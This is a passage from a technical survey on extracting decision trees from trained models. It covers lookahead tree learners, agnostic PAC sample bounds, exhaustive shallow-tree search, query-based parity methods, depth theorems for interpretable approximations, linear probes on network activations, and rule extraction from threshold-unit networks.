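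2. It keeps the best combination, discards the greedy subtrees and uses GOSDT to find an optimal subtree for each branch.

A greater lookahead depth slows the first stage and speeds up the second. For many features, the total time is lowest when the lookahead depth is (d − 1)/2, where d is the depth of the tree. At depth five, the first stage searches two levels and leaves three for the second. The time then grows with n³ instead of n⁵, where n is the number of features. For 50 features, this reduces the time by a factor of 2,500, ignoring constants.

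A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one test ahead. It chooses the root by completing the tree greedily below every possible first test, then does the same at each child, which takes O(mn²d²) time in total. On the XOR model, it tries x1 as a first test and the greedy learner then finds x2, so LicketySPLIT recovers the four-leaf tree without any queries. It normally fails on an XOR of three features, because after one correct test the greedy learner is left with the original two-feature XOR problem.

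Babbar and colleagues prove that neither version can do worse on its training objective than a greedy learner that uses entropy under the same limits. At each choice, the search considers the greedy learner's test along with all the others, so it picks a different test only if that test is at least as good. Older lookahead methods had no such guarantee and sometimes produced worse trees than greedy growing. Babbar and colleagues also construct distributions on which SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate and greedy growing is close to chance. But they do not bound how far SPLIT's tree can be from the optimum, so the evidence that it is "near-optimal" is experimental.

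The experiments covered nine data sets, mostly with trees of depth five. On a bicycle-hire data set, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, and all three had similar losses on new cases. In some settings, even LicketySPLIT came within 0.001 of the best possible training objective. On a reoffending data set, SPLIT had 31.9 per cent error after about a second. Balcan and Sharma's tunable criterion had 31.6 per cent error but took about ten minutes for each parameter setting.

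The possible gain in accuracy over greedy trees is modest on most data. Earlier studies that Babbar and colleagues cite found that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate on average, though the difference reached ten points on some data sets.

### Applying the methods to a source model

None of the four papers extracts a tree from a trained model. The table shows what each method needs and how it was tested.

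| Method | Access to the target | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Membership queries | Bounded tree size for uniform inputs, if a tree with s leaves matches the target | Proofs only |
| Higher-order criterion | Random labelled inputs | Error of O(opt_s) + ε for uniform inputs | Proofs only |
| Top-k | Any labelled sample | Most accurate tree in its search space | Ordinary data |
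| SPLIT and LicketySPLIT | Any labelled sample | Training objective no worse than a greedy tree's | Ordinary data |

SPLIT comes the closest of any of them to using a trained model, in its treatment of continuous features. Babbar and colleagues first train a boosted ensemble of one-test trees on the data and keep only the thresholds that are useful to the ensemble, which leaves between 39 and 99 yes/no features. SPLIT then learns from the original labels, not from the ensemble's predictions.

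Top-k and SPLIT would need no changes for extraction. If the source model labels the examples, accuracy on them becomes fidelity, and SPLIT's guarantee means that its tree balances fidelity and size on the sample at least as well as a greedy tree. Neither method requires uniformly distributed inputs, so the sample can consist of real inputs.

Top-k also works with any rule for scoring features, so an extractor could rank the candidates by influence. Top-1 would then solve the XOR model. On the model built from a, b and y, Top-2 would try y and either a or b at the root, so with a large enough depth limit its search would include the small tree that the influence learner misses. The almost polynomial method for uniform inputs uses a similar search.

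## When no small tree matches the model

The guarantees for Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's search, Bshouty's algorithm and the influence learner all assume that some small tree matches the source model exactly. Few trained networks are likely to satisfy that assumption. In the promoter task, for example, the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, and Craven thought that only a fairly large tree could represent them. A user who wants a readable tree from such a network has to accept some disagreement between the two, and the extractor should keep that disagreement as small as possible.

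### The most faithful tree of a given size

Agnostic PAC learning makes this the definition of success. Let H be the set of trees that the extractor may return, such as all trees with at most 16 leaves, and let opt be the lowest fidelity error of any tree in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extractor must return a tree h in H with

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ opt + ε,

where f is the source model. If some tree in H matches the model, opt is zero and this is the ordinary PAC guarantee.

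Craven considered this definition more appropriate for rule extraction, in several respects, than ordinary PAC learning or weak learning. A guarantee of arbitrarily high fidelity is of little interest if the tree is too complex to understand. Users also don't usually know in advance whether a small tree can express what a network computes. With the agnostic guarantee, they can fix the size first. Craven gave the example of requesting the most faithful tree with no more than five nodes.

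The agnostic guarantee is only relative to the best tree of the allowed size. No 16-leaf tree reaches 75 per cent fidelity to the majority function on 51 features, so an extractor limited to 16 leaves can meet the guarantee on that model and still return a poor tree.

To meet the standard, an extractor can draw m inputs and return whichever tree in H disagrees with the model on the fewest. This works if the sample measures the fidelity of every tree in H to within ε/2. The chosen tree may then look better than it is by up to ε/2, and the best tree may look worse than it is by up to ε/2, so their true fidelities differ by at most ε. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of ε/2, and giving each tree an equal share of δ, leads to

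m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)).

For 50 Boolean features, 16 leaves and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 71,638 inputs, about 40 times the 1,778 that are enough when some tree fits every example. When a perfect tree exists, the extractor can reject a candidate after a single disagreement, but otherwise it has to measure how often each candidate disagrees with the model. A finer analysis replaces 1/ε² with roughly (opt + ε)/ε², where opt is the best tree's error rate, so fewer inputs are needed when that tree is nearly perfect.

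The same sample shows how much the size limit reduces fidelity. Suppose the best 16-leaf tree agrees with the model on 82 per cent of the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no tree of that size has a true fidelity above 84.5 per cent. The sample is also large enough for all smaller trees, so the user can see how fidelity rises with size before choosing a limit.

Rule extraction requires sampling even when the source model is completely known. In Boix-Adserà's perfect distillation, 60 inputs were enough because the algorithm used them only to find where real inputs lie. In agnostic distillation, every available tree may disagree with the model somewhere, and the right choice depends on how likely real inputs are to fall where each tree disagrees. Suppose two candidate trees have fidelities of 53 and 47 per cent, and each is right exactly where the other is wrong. An extractor needs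 about 750 real inputs to pick the better one with 95 per cent confidence, however much is known about the model.

### Searching every shallow tree

Finding the tree with the fewest disagreements is at least as hard as finding one with none, so the earlier NP-hardness results apply here too. But the search is feasible for very shallow trees. Auer, Holte and Maass (1995), in *Theory and Applications of Agnostic PAC-Learning with Small Decision Trees*, presented T2, an algorithm that finds the best tree with at most two levels of tests in time almost linear in the number of examples. With 50 Boolean features there are about 2 million such trees, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives a required sample of about 14,600 inputs.

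The same approach works for deeper trees. For d levels, n features and m examples, Craven gives the running time as

O(n^d · m^(d−1) · log m).

The powers of m come from the possible thresholds on continuous features, which give each test above the bottom level up to nm candidates. The bottom tests take less time to find because moving a threshold above them past one example sends only that example to a different branch, so the search can update its previous result. With 50 features and 10,000 examples, each extra level multiplies the time by 500,000. Two levels take about 3 × 10^8 steps, three take 2 × 10^14, and four take 8 × 10^19.

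Boolean features have no thresholds to search, so each extra level multiplies the time by only about 100. When k equals the number of features, Top-k becomes this kind of exhaustive search, so it also meets the agnostic standard if the sample is large enough.

Auer and colleagues compared T2 with C4.5 on 15 data sets, using the original labels. Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, quotes their statement that T2's accuracy "rivalled or surpassed" C4.5's on eight, including all but one of the data sets with only continuous features. Craven wrote that T2 was more accurate on only five and much worse on several others. Both accounts can be correct if the two programs were about equally accurate on three of the eight.

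Quinlan then changed how C4.5 chooses tests on continuous features and ran his own comparison with T2 on 14 tasks. The revised C4.5 had the lower error on ten of them. T2 did better on breast cancer, with 4.1 per cent error against 5.3, but much worse on vehicle silhouettes, with 38.1 per cent against 27.1. T2's trees were, on average, less than half the size of C4.5's.

T2 was too slow on tasks with more than four classes, so he had to leave them out. It can split a continuous feature into several intervals at the second level, and with its default settings the running time grows with C⁴(C + 1)² for C classes. Going from two classes to six multiplies that factor by 441. A source model with two possible outputs avoids the problem.

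T2's guarantee did not make it the better learner in these tests. The guarantee compares T2's tree only with other two-level trees, and two levels were too few for some tasks. The data sets in Quinlan's comparison were also small, with 57 to 3,772 cases. In extraction, the source model can label a much larger sample, but T2's tree is still limited to two levels. TREPAN often needed only a few levels, but it used m-of-n tests.

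T2 may be more useful for diagnosis, a use Auer and colleagues also proposed. If even the best two-level tree fits the data badly, the cause is the size limit, and a better search would not help. An extractor could run T2 on a sample labelled by the source model and compare the result with a greedy tree of the same depth to measure how much fidelity the greedy search loses for trees this shallow.

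### What queries add when inputs are uniform

Exhaustive search uses the source model only to label a sample. An extractor that also chooses which inputs the model labels can work much faster if all inputs are equally likely and the output need not be a tree. Blanc and colleagues credit Kushilevitz and Mansour with a polynomial-time query algorithm for trees of polynomial size, and Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans (2008) with extending it to the agnostic setting.

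*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) reaches a similar result by treating parities as weak hypotheses. If true and false are written as +1 and −1, as in the higher-order splitting criterion, the parity of a set of features is their product. The function that equals 1 on the inputs reaching a leaf at depth k, and 0 elsewhere, is the average of 2^k parities, some with their signs reversed. A tree with s leaves adds or subtracts s such averages. So if the tree's correlation with the source model is c, at least one parity has a correlation with the model of at least c/s in absolute value.

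For instance, a tree with 90 per cent fidelity has a correlation of 0.8 with the model. If the tree has 16 leaves, some parity has a correlation with the model of at least 0.05 in absolute value, so either that parity or its negation agrees with the model on at least 52.5 per cent of inputs.

A method by Goldreich and Levin finds this parity with queries. The squared correlations of all 2^n parities add up to 1, so at most 400 of them can have a correlation of 0.05 or more. The method divides the parities into those that include x1 and those that do not, then divides each group by x2, and so on through all the features. It discards any group whose squared correlations add up to less than 0.0025. At most 400 groups can remain after each round, so the search stays small for 50 features. To estimate a group's total, the method runs the model on pairs of inputs that share the values of all the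 features it has not yet considered. Random examples would almost never contain such pairs in the early rounds.

Boosting then combines the parities into an accurate hypothesis. Ordinary boosting changes the input distribution, but the search for parities needs uniform inputs, so the 2009 algorithm changes the labels instead. The number of rounds grows with (s/ε)², which is about 100,000 for s = 16 and ε = 0.05, before constant factors. Even if the same parities appear many times, the weighted combination explains little to a reader.

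The almost polynomial method of Blanc and colleagues, which outputs an actual tree, also works agnostically, with error at most ε above that of the best tree with s leaves. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* gives an agnostic guarantee for growing trees greedily on monotone models, and a lower bound showing that the greedy tree may need s^Ω̃(log s) leaves.

*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) proves that queries do not help agnostic learning under uniform inputs if each one differs from a random example in only a constant number of features. Measurements of influence use queries of this type, since they flip one feature at a time. The result does not apply to the search for parities, whose paired inputs can differ in many features at once.

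Real inputs are seldom uniform, and researchers have recently studied how much computation it takes to check this assumption. A testable learner may reject the data, but if it accepts, its guarantee must hold whether or not the inputs were uniform. It must also usually accept uniform inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a testable version of the tree learner with queries, which runs in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)). Adding the check therefore brings the running time back to quasi-polynomial, the level Mehta and Raghavan achieved without queries. On medical records, such an extractor would probably reject the data as non-uniform and return no tree.

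### Why queries stop helping under arbitrary distributions

If the extractor has to succeed under every input distribution, queries don't expand the classes of functions it can learn. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), Feldman (2009) showed that any class an algorithm can learn agnostically with queries under every distribution can also be learned agnostically from random examples alone.

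A simple simulation shows why this holds for trees. Suppose that an algorithm A uses queries to find a nearly optimal tree for every source model and every distribution. An extractor without queries can run A as follows:

1. Draw labelled real inputs until the sample is large enough to measure every tree's fidelity accurately. For 16-leaf trees, 71,638 are enough to measure it to within 2.5 points.
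2. Run A as if these inputs, each equally likely, were the whole distribution.
3. When A queries an input in the sample, return its recorded label. When A queries any other input, return 0.

The answers describe a strange source model, but A has to work for every model. Inputs outside the sample have probability zero in this run, so the invented answers cannot affect the fidelity A must achieve. So A returns a tree that is nearly optimal on the sample, and therefore on the real distribution too.

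The simulation would fail if A only had to work for models that match a small tree, because the invented zeros might not fit any such tree. This is why Bshouty's algorithm can benefit from queries under every distribution while an agnostic learner cannot.

For extraction, this result means that a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs may give no information about its outputs on real ones. Labelling real inputs is still useful, since the simulation depends on it. Trained networks are usually more regular than the model in the simulation, and TREPAN's artificial inputs helped on some tasks. The drop in fidelity on telephone faults is the kind of failure the worst case allows.

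### Which models have shallow, faithful trees

Agnostic learning takes the fidelity of the best tree as given. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how high that fidelity can be. For a fixed source model and set F of tests, it analyzes how deep a tree must be to reach a fidelity of 1 − ε under every input distribution. It distinguishes three outcomes and illustrates them with a model that outputs 1 inside a disk of radius 1 in the plane.

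| Tests | Possible inputs | Outcome for the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | The whole plane | Not approximable: on some distributions, no tree reaches high fidelity |
| All straight lines | The whole plane | Approximable but not interpretable: a finite tree always exists, but no limit on its depth holds for every distribution |
| All straight lines | None between radius 1 and 1.1 | Uniformly interpretable: one depth is enough for every distribution and every ε |

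A tree that splits only on vertical lines cannot separate two points that lie one above the other. If half of the inputs are at the disk's centre and the other half are two units directly above it, every such tree has a fidelity of 50 per cent.

If its tests can use any straight line, a tree can divide the plane into cells small enough for any given distribution and any ε, but the number of cells has to grow as the inputs concentrate near the edge of the disk. Suppose the inputs lie on two circles, of radius 0.9999 and 1.0001, with the circle and the angle chosen at random. A straight line can pass between the circles over an arc of at most 0.64 per cent of the way round. A tree of depth five has at most 31 tests, so it can separate the circles over at most 20 per cent of the angles. At the other angles it gives the same answer on both circles and is right half the time, which limits its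 fidelity to about 60 per cent. For any fixed depth, this limit falls towards 50 per cent as the circles move closer together.

A small tree can match the model exactly when there is a gap around the disk that contains no inputs. If no inputs lie between radius 1 and 1.1, the boundary of a regular octagon fits in the gap, and a tree that tests the octagon's eight sides in turn matches the model on every possible input. With a gap of 0.01, the polygon needs 23 sides, but this number does not depend on the distribution or on ε.

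Bressan and colleagues prove that every source model falls into one of these three categories if F has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the tests in F can label in every possible way, and for straight lines in the plane it is three. If any function of ε limits the necessary depth for all distributions, even if only for small enough ε, then so does a constant κ that depends only on the model and F. The theorem therefore rules out models that need trees whose depth grows slowly with the required fidelity, for example in proportion to log(1/ε). A similar result holds for other measures of complexity, including circuit size.

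A model's category depends heavily on the tests a tree can use. Suppose a network has a single unit that outputs 1 when x1 + x2 > 0, where both features are continuous. One test on the sum matches the network exactly. With tests on single features, as in C4.5, the model is approximable but not interpretable. For example, suppose x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 is equally likely to be −x1 + 0.001 or −x1 − 0.001. Each test can separate the two outputs for at most 0.2 per cent of the values of x1, so a tree of depth five has a fidelity of at most about 53 per cent.

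A gap between the two classes, called a margin, can help here too. Bressan and colleagues cite a bound by Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri on the depth a tree needs to fit a linear classifier with such a margin.

### How a weak advantage leads to constant depth

The proof starts with a fixed advantage, for instance γ = 0.1. The question is then whether there is a depth d such that, on every distribution, some tree of depth at most d is right at least 60 per cent of the time.

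If there is no such depth, every d has a hard distribution on which all trees of depth up to d err more than 40 per cent of the time. Suppose someone proposes a function r(ε) as a limit on the depth needed for error ε. Bressan and colleagues refute it with a mixture of hard distributions in which the n-th has weight 2^(−n). The third has weight 1/8, and they choose it to be hard for depth r(0.05). A tree with error at most 0.05 on the whole mixture has error at most 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 on this part, so it must be deeper than r(0.05). By the same argument, the limit fails at ε = 0.025 because of the fourth part, at 0.0125 because of the fifth, and so on to arbitrarily high fidelity.

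If there is such a depth, boosting gives a first bound. Bressan and colleagues modify TopDown so that it replaces every leaf with a whole tree of depth at most d in each phase. Each phase multiplies the potential by at most 1 − 2γ², and the final tree has a depth of at most about

(d/(2γ²)) · ln(1/(2ε)).

For d = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 115, close to the 113 levels calculated earlier for Kearns and Mansour's criterion.

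This bound still grows as ε shrinks. To remove ε, the proof first constructs a tree that is right on every input in a finite set U:

1. For every distribution over U, some tree of depth at most d is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem reverses the order of choice. It gives a single way of drawing trees at random such that, on each input in U, the drawn tree is right with probability about 1/2 + γ or more.
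2. Some fixed number r of these trees has a majority vote that is right on every input in U.
3. A single tree can compute the vote. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on, gives a depth of at most rd.

Because the trees have finite VC dimension, step 2 can use Vapnik and Chervonenkis's uniform convergence theorem, which gives a value of r that depends on γ and the VC dimension but not on the size of U. Adding up the failure probabilities for each input in U would instead require about ln|U|/(2γ²) trees, which grows with U.

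The next step is to choose U large and representative enough that every tree of depth up to rd has an error on U within ε of its error on the real distribution. Such a set exists because these trees also have a finite VC dimension. The voting tree makes no errors on U, so its error on the real distribution is at most ε. A smaller ε requires a larger U, but the depth remains at most rd.

If F has infinite VC dimension, only the logarithmic bound applies. Bressan and colleagues do not know whether a constant depth is always enough in this case too.

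### What the theorem leaves uncomputed

Bressan and colleagues prove that shallow trees exist but explicitly leave aside how many examples or how much computation it takes to find them. Their paper gives no procedure for deciding which category a trained network belongs to, or for finding d, γ or κ.

The constant in the proof can also be very large. If the trees of depth d have a VC dimension of 10, then r, the number of trees in the vote, depends on a second dimension that the proof shows only to be less than 2^11 = 2,048. With γ = 0.1, r could be on the order of 2,048/γ², or about 200,000. The logarithmic bound is far smaller at any fidelity a user would ask for.

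Even when the depth stays constant, different levels of fidelity may require different trees. In one of Bressan and colleagues' examples, the inputs are whole numbers, the model outputs 1 only on 0, and each test checks whether the input lies between 1 and some number k. Half of the inputs are 0, and the other numbers become rarer as they get larger. One test is enough for any ε, but a smaller ε requires a larger k, so no single tree works for every ε.

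If someone knew κ for a given network, they could use the extension of T2 to deeper trees to extract a tree. Some tree of depth κ has error at most ε, so the agnostic guarantee would give a tree with error at most 2ε. But for κ = 8, 50 features and 10,000 examples, Craven's formula gives about 5 × 10^42 steps.

With Boolean features, the three categories do little to separate readable models from unreadable ones. A tree can test all n features on every path, so every model is uniformly interpretable with κ at most n, provided that F includes a test for each feature. The parity of 20 features is therefore in the same category as the AND of two features, even though its tree has about a million leaves.

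## Using the model's internal activations

A membership query reveals only the source model's output. Someone with a copy of a neural network can also read its weights and record its activations, the values its internal units produce. Koch and colleagues' hardness theorem covers extractors with a complete description of the model, so this access cannot help with every model. It can help if training leaves the activations in a convenient form. Boix-Adserà describes one such form and proves that an extractor can then recover a hidden decision tree in polynomial time when inputs are uniformly distributed.

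### Distillation with full access to the model

PAC-distillation, the setting of Boix-Adserà's sample bound, gives the extractor this access. The extractor receives random inputs and a source model f from a class F, stored, for example, as a list of weights. It must return a model from a target class G. The extractor can always label the inputs with f and run an ordinary PAC learner, so distillation is never harder than learning. It can be far easier, for example when F and G are the same class and the extractor can return f itself.

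Distillation algorithms can also be chained. If one distills F into G with error ε₁ and another distills G into H with error ε₂, the combined error is at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the combined failure probability is likewise at most the sum of the two. For example, an extractor could convert a network into a table of outputs for the features that matter, then convert the table into a tree.

Going from the network to the table needs only queries. A function whose output depends on only k of its n features is called a k-junta. Given any two inputs with different outputs, the halving search described earlier finds a relevant feature. To look for more, the extractor draws pairs of random inputs that agree on all the features found so far. While a relevant feature is missing, the two outputs differ with probability at least 2^(−k). For k = 5, an extractor that stops after 148 pairs in a row with equal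 outputs has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing a feature. It then fills in the table with another 32 runs of the network.

The table has 2^k rows, however, and a 16-leaf tree can test 15 different features, so the table can need 32,768 rows for a function that 16 rules describe. To find the small tree directly, the extractor has to determine which tests belong on the same path.

### Path conditions in the activations

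A path condition is the AND of the test results on a path that starts at the root and ends at any node. Let φ(x) be the list of all m activations on input x. Boix-Adserà assumes that the network computes some tree and that, for each path condition S in that tree, there are weights w_S with

w_S · φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies S, and 0 otherwise.

This must hold for every input x, and the length of the weight vector w_S (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) must be at most τ. The assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that trained networks encode meaningful features as linear functions of their activations.

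Take a model over 50 Boolean features that outputs x2 when x1 is true and x3 when x1 is false. Its tree has depth 2 and four leaves. Suppose the network has four internal units. One always has the value 1, and the other three have the values

a = x1, b = (x1 and x2), c = (not x1 and x3).

The output is b + c. All seven path conditions are linear functions of the activations:

| Path condition | Linear function |
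|---|---|
| None (the root) | 1 |
| x1 | a |
| not x1 | 1 − a |
| x1 and x2 | b |
| x1 and not x2 | a − b |
| not x1 and x3 | c |
| not x1 and not x3 | 1 − a − c |

The last row has the longest weight vector, with length √3, so the assumption holds with τ ≈ 1.73.

A network can compute the tree without satisfying the assumption. The output does not use unit a, so removing that unit does not change the output. But the remaining activations are then the same when x1 is true and x2 is false as when x1 and x3 are both false, so no function of them, linear or not, can recover x1.

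### Finding the paths and assembling the tree

The extractor does not know the tree, so it has to search for its path conditions. It tests each candidate with a linear probe, a linear function of the activations that it fits to the candidate's values. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty condition, which every input satisfies.
2. Fit a probe to each candidate of the current length, using uniformly random inputs and weights of length at most τ. Keep the candidate if the mean squared error is small enough.
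3. Extend every candidate that passed by one more feature, either true or false, in all possible ways.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates reach the depth limit.
5. Find the most faithful tree whose path conditions are all among the candidates.

In the example, the empty condition passes and has 100 extensions, because each of the 50 features can be true or false. The probes for "x1" and "not x1" fit perfectly. The best probe for x2 is 1/2 − a/2 + b, which equals x2 when x1 is true but is always 1/2 when x1 is false. Its mean squared error is 1/8, and Boix-Adserà's algorithm rejects one-feature conditions with errors that large. The condition x3 fails in the same way, and the best probe for a feature the network doesn't use has an error of 1/4. Only "x1" and "not x1" pass, and together they have 196 extensions, compared with 4,900 possible conditions on two features.

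To assemble the tree, the extractor draws real inputs and computes a value v_S for each candidate S. This value is an average over all the drawn inputs, where an input that satisfies S counts as 1 if the model outputs 1 and as -1 if the model outputs 0, and every other input counts as 0. A leaf should predict 1 if its value is positive and 0 if it is negative, and it then adds |v_S| to the tree's score. The score equals twice the tree's fidelity minus one.

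With uniform inputs, the four true leaves have values of 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. Their score is 1, so the fidelity is 100 per cent. If the tree tested x4 instead of x2 where x1 is true, both leaves there would have a value of 0. The score would fall to 1/2 and the fidelity to 75 per cent. Dynamic programming finds the best subtree below each candidate, as in the exhaustive method for finding the smallest tree, but here it handles 297 conditions instead of 3^50.

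In the proof, the extractor estimates every v_S to within ε/s. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 120,000 real inputs in this example for ε = δ = 0.05. But if the extractor computes all the values from one sample, the highest-scoring tree matches the model on every input in that sample. The finite-class bound for four-leaf trees then applies, and 383 inputs are enough.

### Where the factor 2^r comes from

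For a tree of depth r, the running time is polynomial in n, m, s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ, B and 2^r, where B is the greatest length of φ(x). The factor 2^r comes from the number of false candidates that may pass the probes.

When the probes fit exactly, at most 8^k τ²B² conditions on k features can pass. Under uniform inputs, the AND of k features has a correlation of 2^(−k), in absolute value, with the parity of those features. If weights of length at most τ reproduce the AND, the vector of correlations between the activations and that parity must have length at least 2^(−k)/τ. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared lengths of these vectors add up to at most the average squared length of φ(x), which is at most B². Therefore at most 4^k τ²B² sets of k features can have conditions that pass. Each set allows 2^k combinations of true and false, which gives the limit. In the example, the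 average squared length is 2, so up to 48 one-feature conditions could have passed, but only two did.

If the inputs are uniform, the search can stop at depth k ≈ log₂(s/ε), because few inputs reach deeper leaves. At that depth 8^k is about (s/ε)³, so the algorithm takes polynomial time. An arbitrary distribution can send most inputs down the deepest path, and the search must then continue to the tree's full depth, r. For a 16-leaf tree, r can range from 4 to 15, so 8^r can range from 4,096 to about 3.5 × 10^13. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether an algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence on depth.

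The probes use uniform inputs even when real inputs are not uniform, because the counting argument requires parities to be uncorrelated. The extractor uses real inputs only to assemble the tree, so it avoids the problem TREPAN had with the telephone data, where artificial inputs biased the tree towards unrealistic cases. However, the linear condition must also hold on unrealistic inputs, and training on real data does nothing to ensure that.

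### Experiments with random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random trees over 100 Boolean features. For each depth from 2 to 5, he generated five trees and trained a five-layer network on each, using 100,000 random examples, or a million for depth 5. At each length, his program kept a fixed number of conditions with the lowest probe error on held-out inputs, instead of setting an error limit.

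| Depth | Conditions kept | Mean fidelity (%) | Lowest fidelity (%) | Probes | Share of all possible conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 2,141 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 97.4 | 87 | 4,090 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 18,341 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 81 | 74 | 6,023 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 93,519 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 74 | 69 | 7,930 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 200 | 98 | 94 | 131,617 | 0.005 |
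| 5 | 1,000 | 99.4 | 97 | 539,362 | 0.02 |

The search found nearly perfect trees after testing a tiny fraction of the possible conditions, so the true path conditions must have ranked near the top among conditions of the same length. This ranking is a weaker property than the theorem assumes, because the program did not limit the length of the weights.

The experiments also do not show that reading activations works better than querying, because they used only shallow trees and uniform inputs, which membership queries handle well. For depth 5 and 100 features, Feldman's query algorithm needs about 6,800 runs of the model, ignoring smaller factors, and does not require fitting probes. A more informative test would use deep, unbalanced trees or a network trained on real data, and compare the result with TREPAN's.

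### How well trained networks satisfy the condition

Most of the evidence that Boix-Adserà cites for linear representations concerns other features. Researchers have used linear functions of activations to recover the sentiment of a text from a language model and the board position from a network trained on Othello. These results show that networks represent some important features linearly, but the algorithm needs much more. If the condition at the top of a subtree fails its probe, the algorithm loses the whole subtree.

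In certain settings, there are proofs that after a network learns a junta (a function that depends on only k of the n input features) by gradient-based training, its activations can represent every other function of those k features with weights whose length depends only on k. These functions include every path condition of a decision tree on the same features. Before training, some of them may need weights of length n^Ω(k). But when k is small, an extractor can already recover the junta quickly from queries alone, so this is also the case where it has the least need to read activations.

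In a real network the linear functions will fit only approximately. Boix-Adserà considers it more natural to assume a small mean squared error, and says that his guarantees "could be extended" to this case, but he does not give a proof. The tolerance would have to be very small for long paths. A condition on k features holds for only a fraction 2^(−k) of uniform inputs, so a probe that always outputs 0 has an error of just 2^(−k). For k = 4 that is 0.0625. The proof that few false conditions pass needs errors below 4^(−k−2), or about 0.00024 for k = 4. (The algorithm as published uses a looser limit than its proof supports. Tightening the limit keeps the running time polynomial in 2^r.)

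If true path conditions have larger errors than that, the extractor can either reject them and lose part of the tree, or raise the limit and risk a much longer search. Measuring the finished tree's fidelity on fresh inputs would still reveal a failure. Keeping a fixed number of the best candidates, as in the experiments, avoids choosing a limit but gives no guarantee.

A test in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* was less encouraging. The source models were five-layer networks trained to imitate an algorithm on graphs with six vertices. The algorithm stores one bit at each vertex and uses a decision tree to update it in each of six rounds. The probes had to reproduce the result of running all six rounds with the tree replaced by a single path condition, so the test involved a more complicated version of the assumption than Boix-Adserà's.

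| Tree depth | Source accuracy | Probe error, any weights | Probe error, short weights | Accuracy of extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.94 | 0.74–0.76 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 0.90–0.91 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.63–0.68 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.66–0.69 |

These errors are too large to support the assumption, but they do not refute it. For a feature with values 0 and 1, a probe with all its weights at zero has a squared error of at most 1, and a constant output of 1/2 has an error of 0.25. Several fitted probes did worse than that, so the fitting procedure probably stopped far from the best weights. The errors at depths 4 and 5 may be lower only because long conditions rarely hold.

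The loss of accuracy has another cause. In one of the runs at depth 2, the program probed every possible condition, but the extracted model was still only 76 per cent accurate. The program took several shortcuts in assembling the trees because the full calculation was too large even for six vertices, and those shortcuts probably account for much of the loss.

### Reading rules from threshold units

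An extractor can work from the weights of a small network whose units are either on or off, without assuming that features are linear. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives two methods for networks of threshold units, which output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold.

One of them writes an exact rule for each unit. It first replaces any feature that has a negative weight with its negation, so that all the weights become positive, and sorts them by size. Craven's five-feature network then outputs 1 when

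6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 + 4(not x5) ≥ 14.

Without x1 the sum can reach only 12, so x1 must be true. The other three conditions must then contribute at least 8, which they do exactly when at least two of them are true. The rule is "x1 and at least two of x2, x3 and not x5", the same one TREPAN's search can find, but finding it here requires no samples or queries.

The method is fast when a unit's rule is a nested series of ANDs and ORs or a single m-of-n test. Otherwise it splits on the feature with the largest weight and handles the true and false cases separately, which can take exponential time and produce an exponentially long rule. Even an irrelevant feature can make the rule longer. For example, a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 is on exactly when at least three of the first six features are true. The seventh feature never affects the output, but when it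 is included, the method doesn't recognize the 3-of-6 test and returns a long formula.

When a network has hidden layers, the method substitutes each layer's rules into the next layer's, so the rules grow quickly. Liu and colleagues therefore limited each AND to three conditions. On 232 voting records from the US House, the extracted rule was 98.3 per cent accurate. It classified members as Democrats if they voted against a freeze on physicians' fees or voted a particular way on three other issues. The fee vote alone was 96.9 per cent accurate. On 5,644 mushrooms, a rule based on odour and spore colour was 99.7 per cent accurate, but training one of the networks much further led to a rule with more than 20 conditions. These accuracy figures were measured on the networks' training data, and they don't measure the rules' fidelity to the networks.

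The other method computes the probability that the network outputs 1, either over all inputs or given the values of certain features. For a single unit, let T(i, s) be the probability that features i to n contribute at least s to the sum. If the features are independent, w_i is the weight of feature i and p_i is the probability that it is true,

T(i, s) = p_i · T(i + 1, s − w_i) + (1 − p_i) · T(i + 1, s).

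On Craven's network with uniform inputs, this gives a probability of 1/2 when x1 is true and 0 when it is false, so the overall probability is 1/4. With integer weights, a threshold of θ requires a table of at most nθ entries instead of a list of 2^n inputs. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the value of θ but not in its number of digits.

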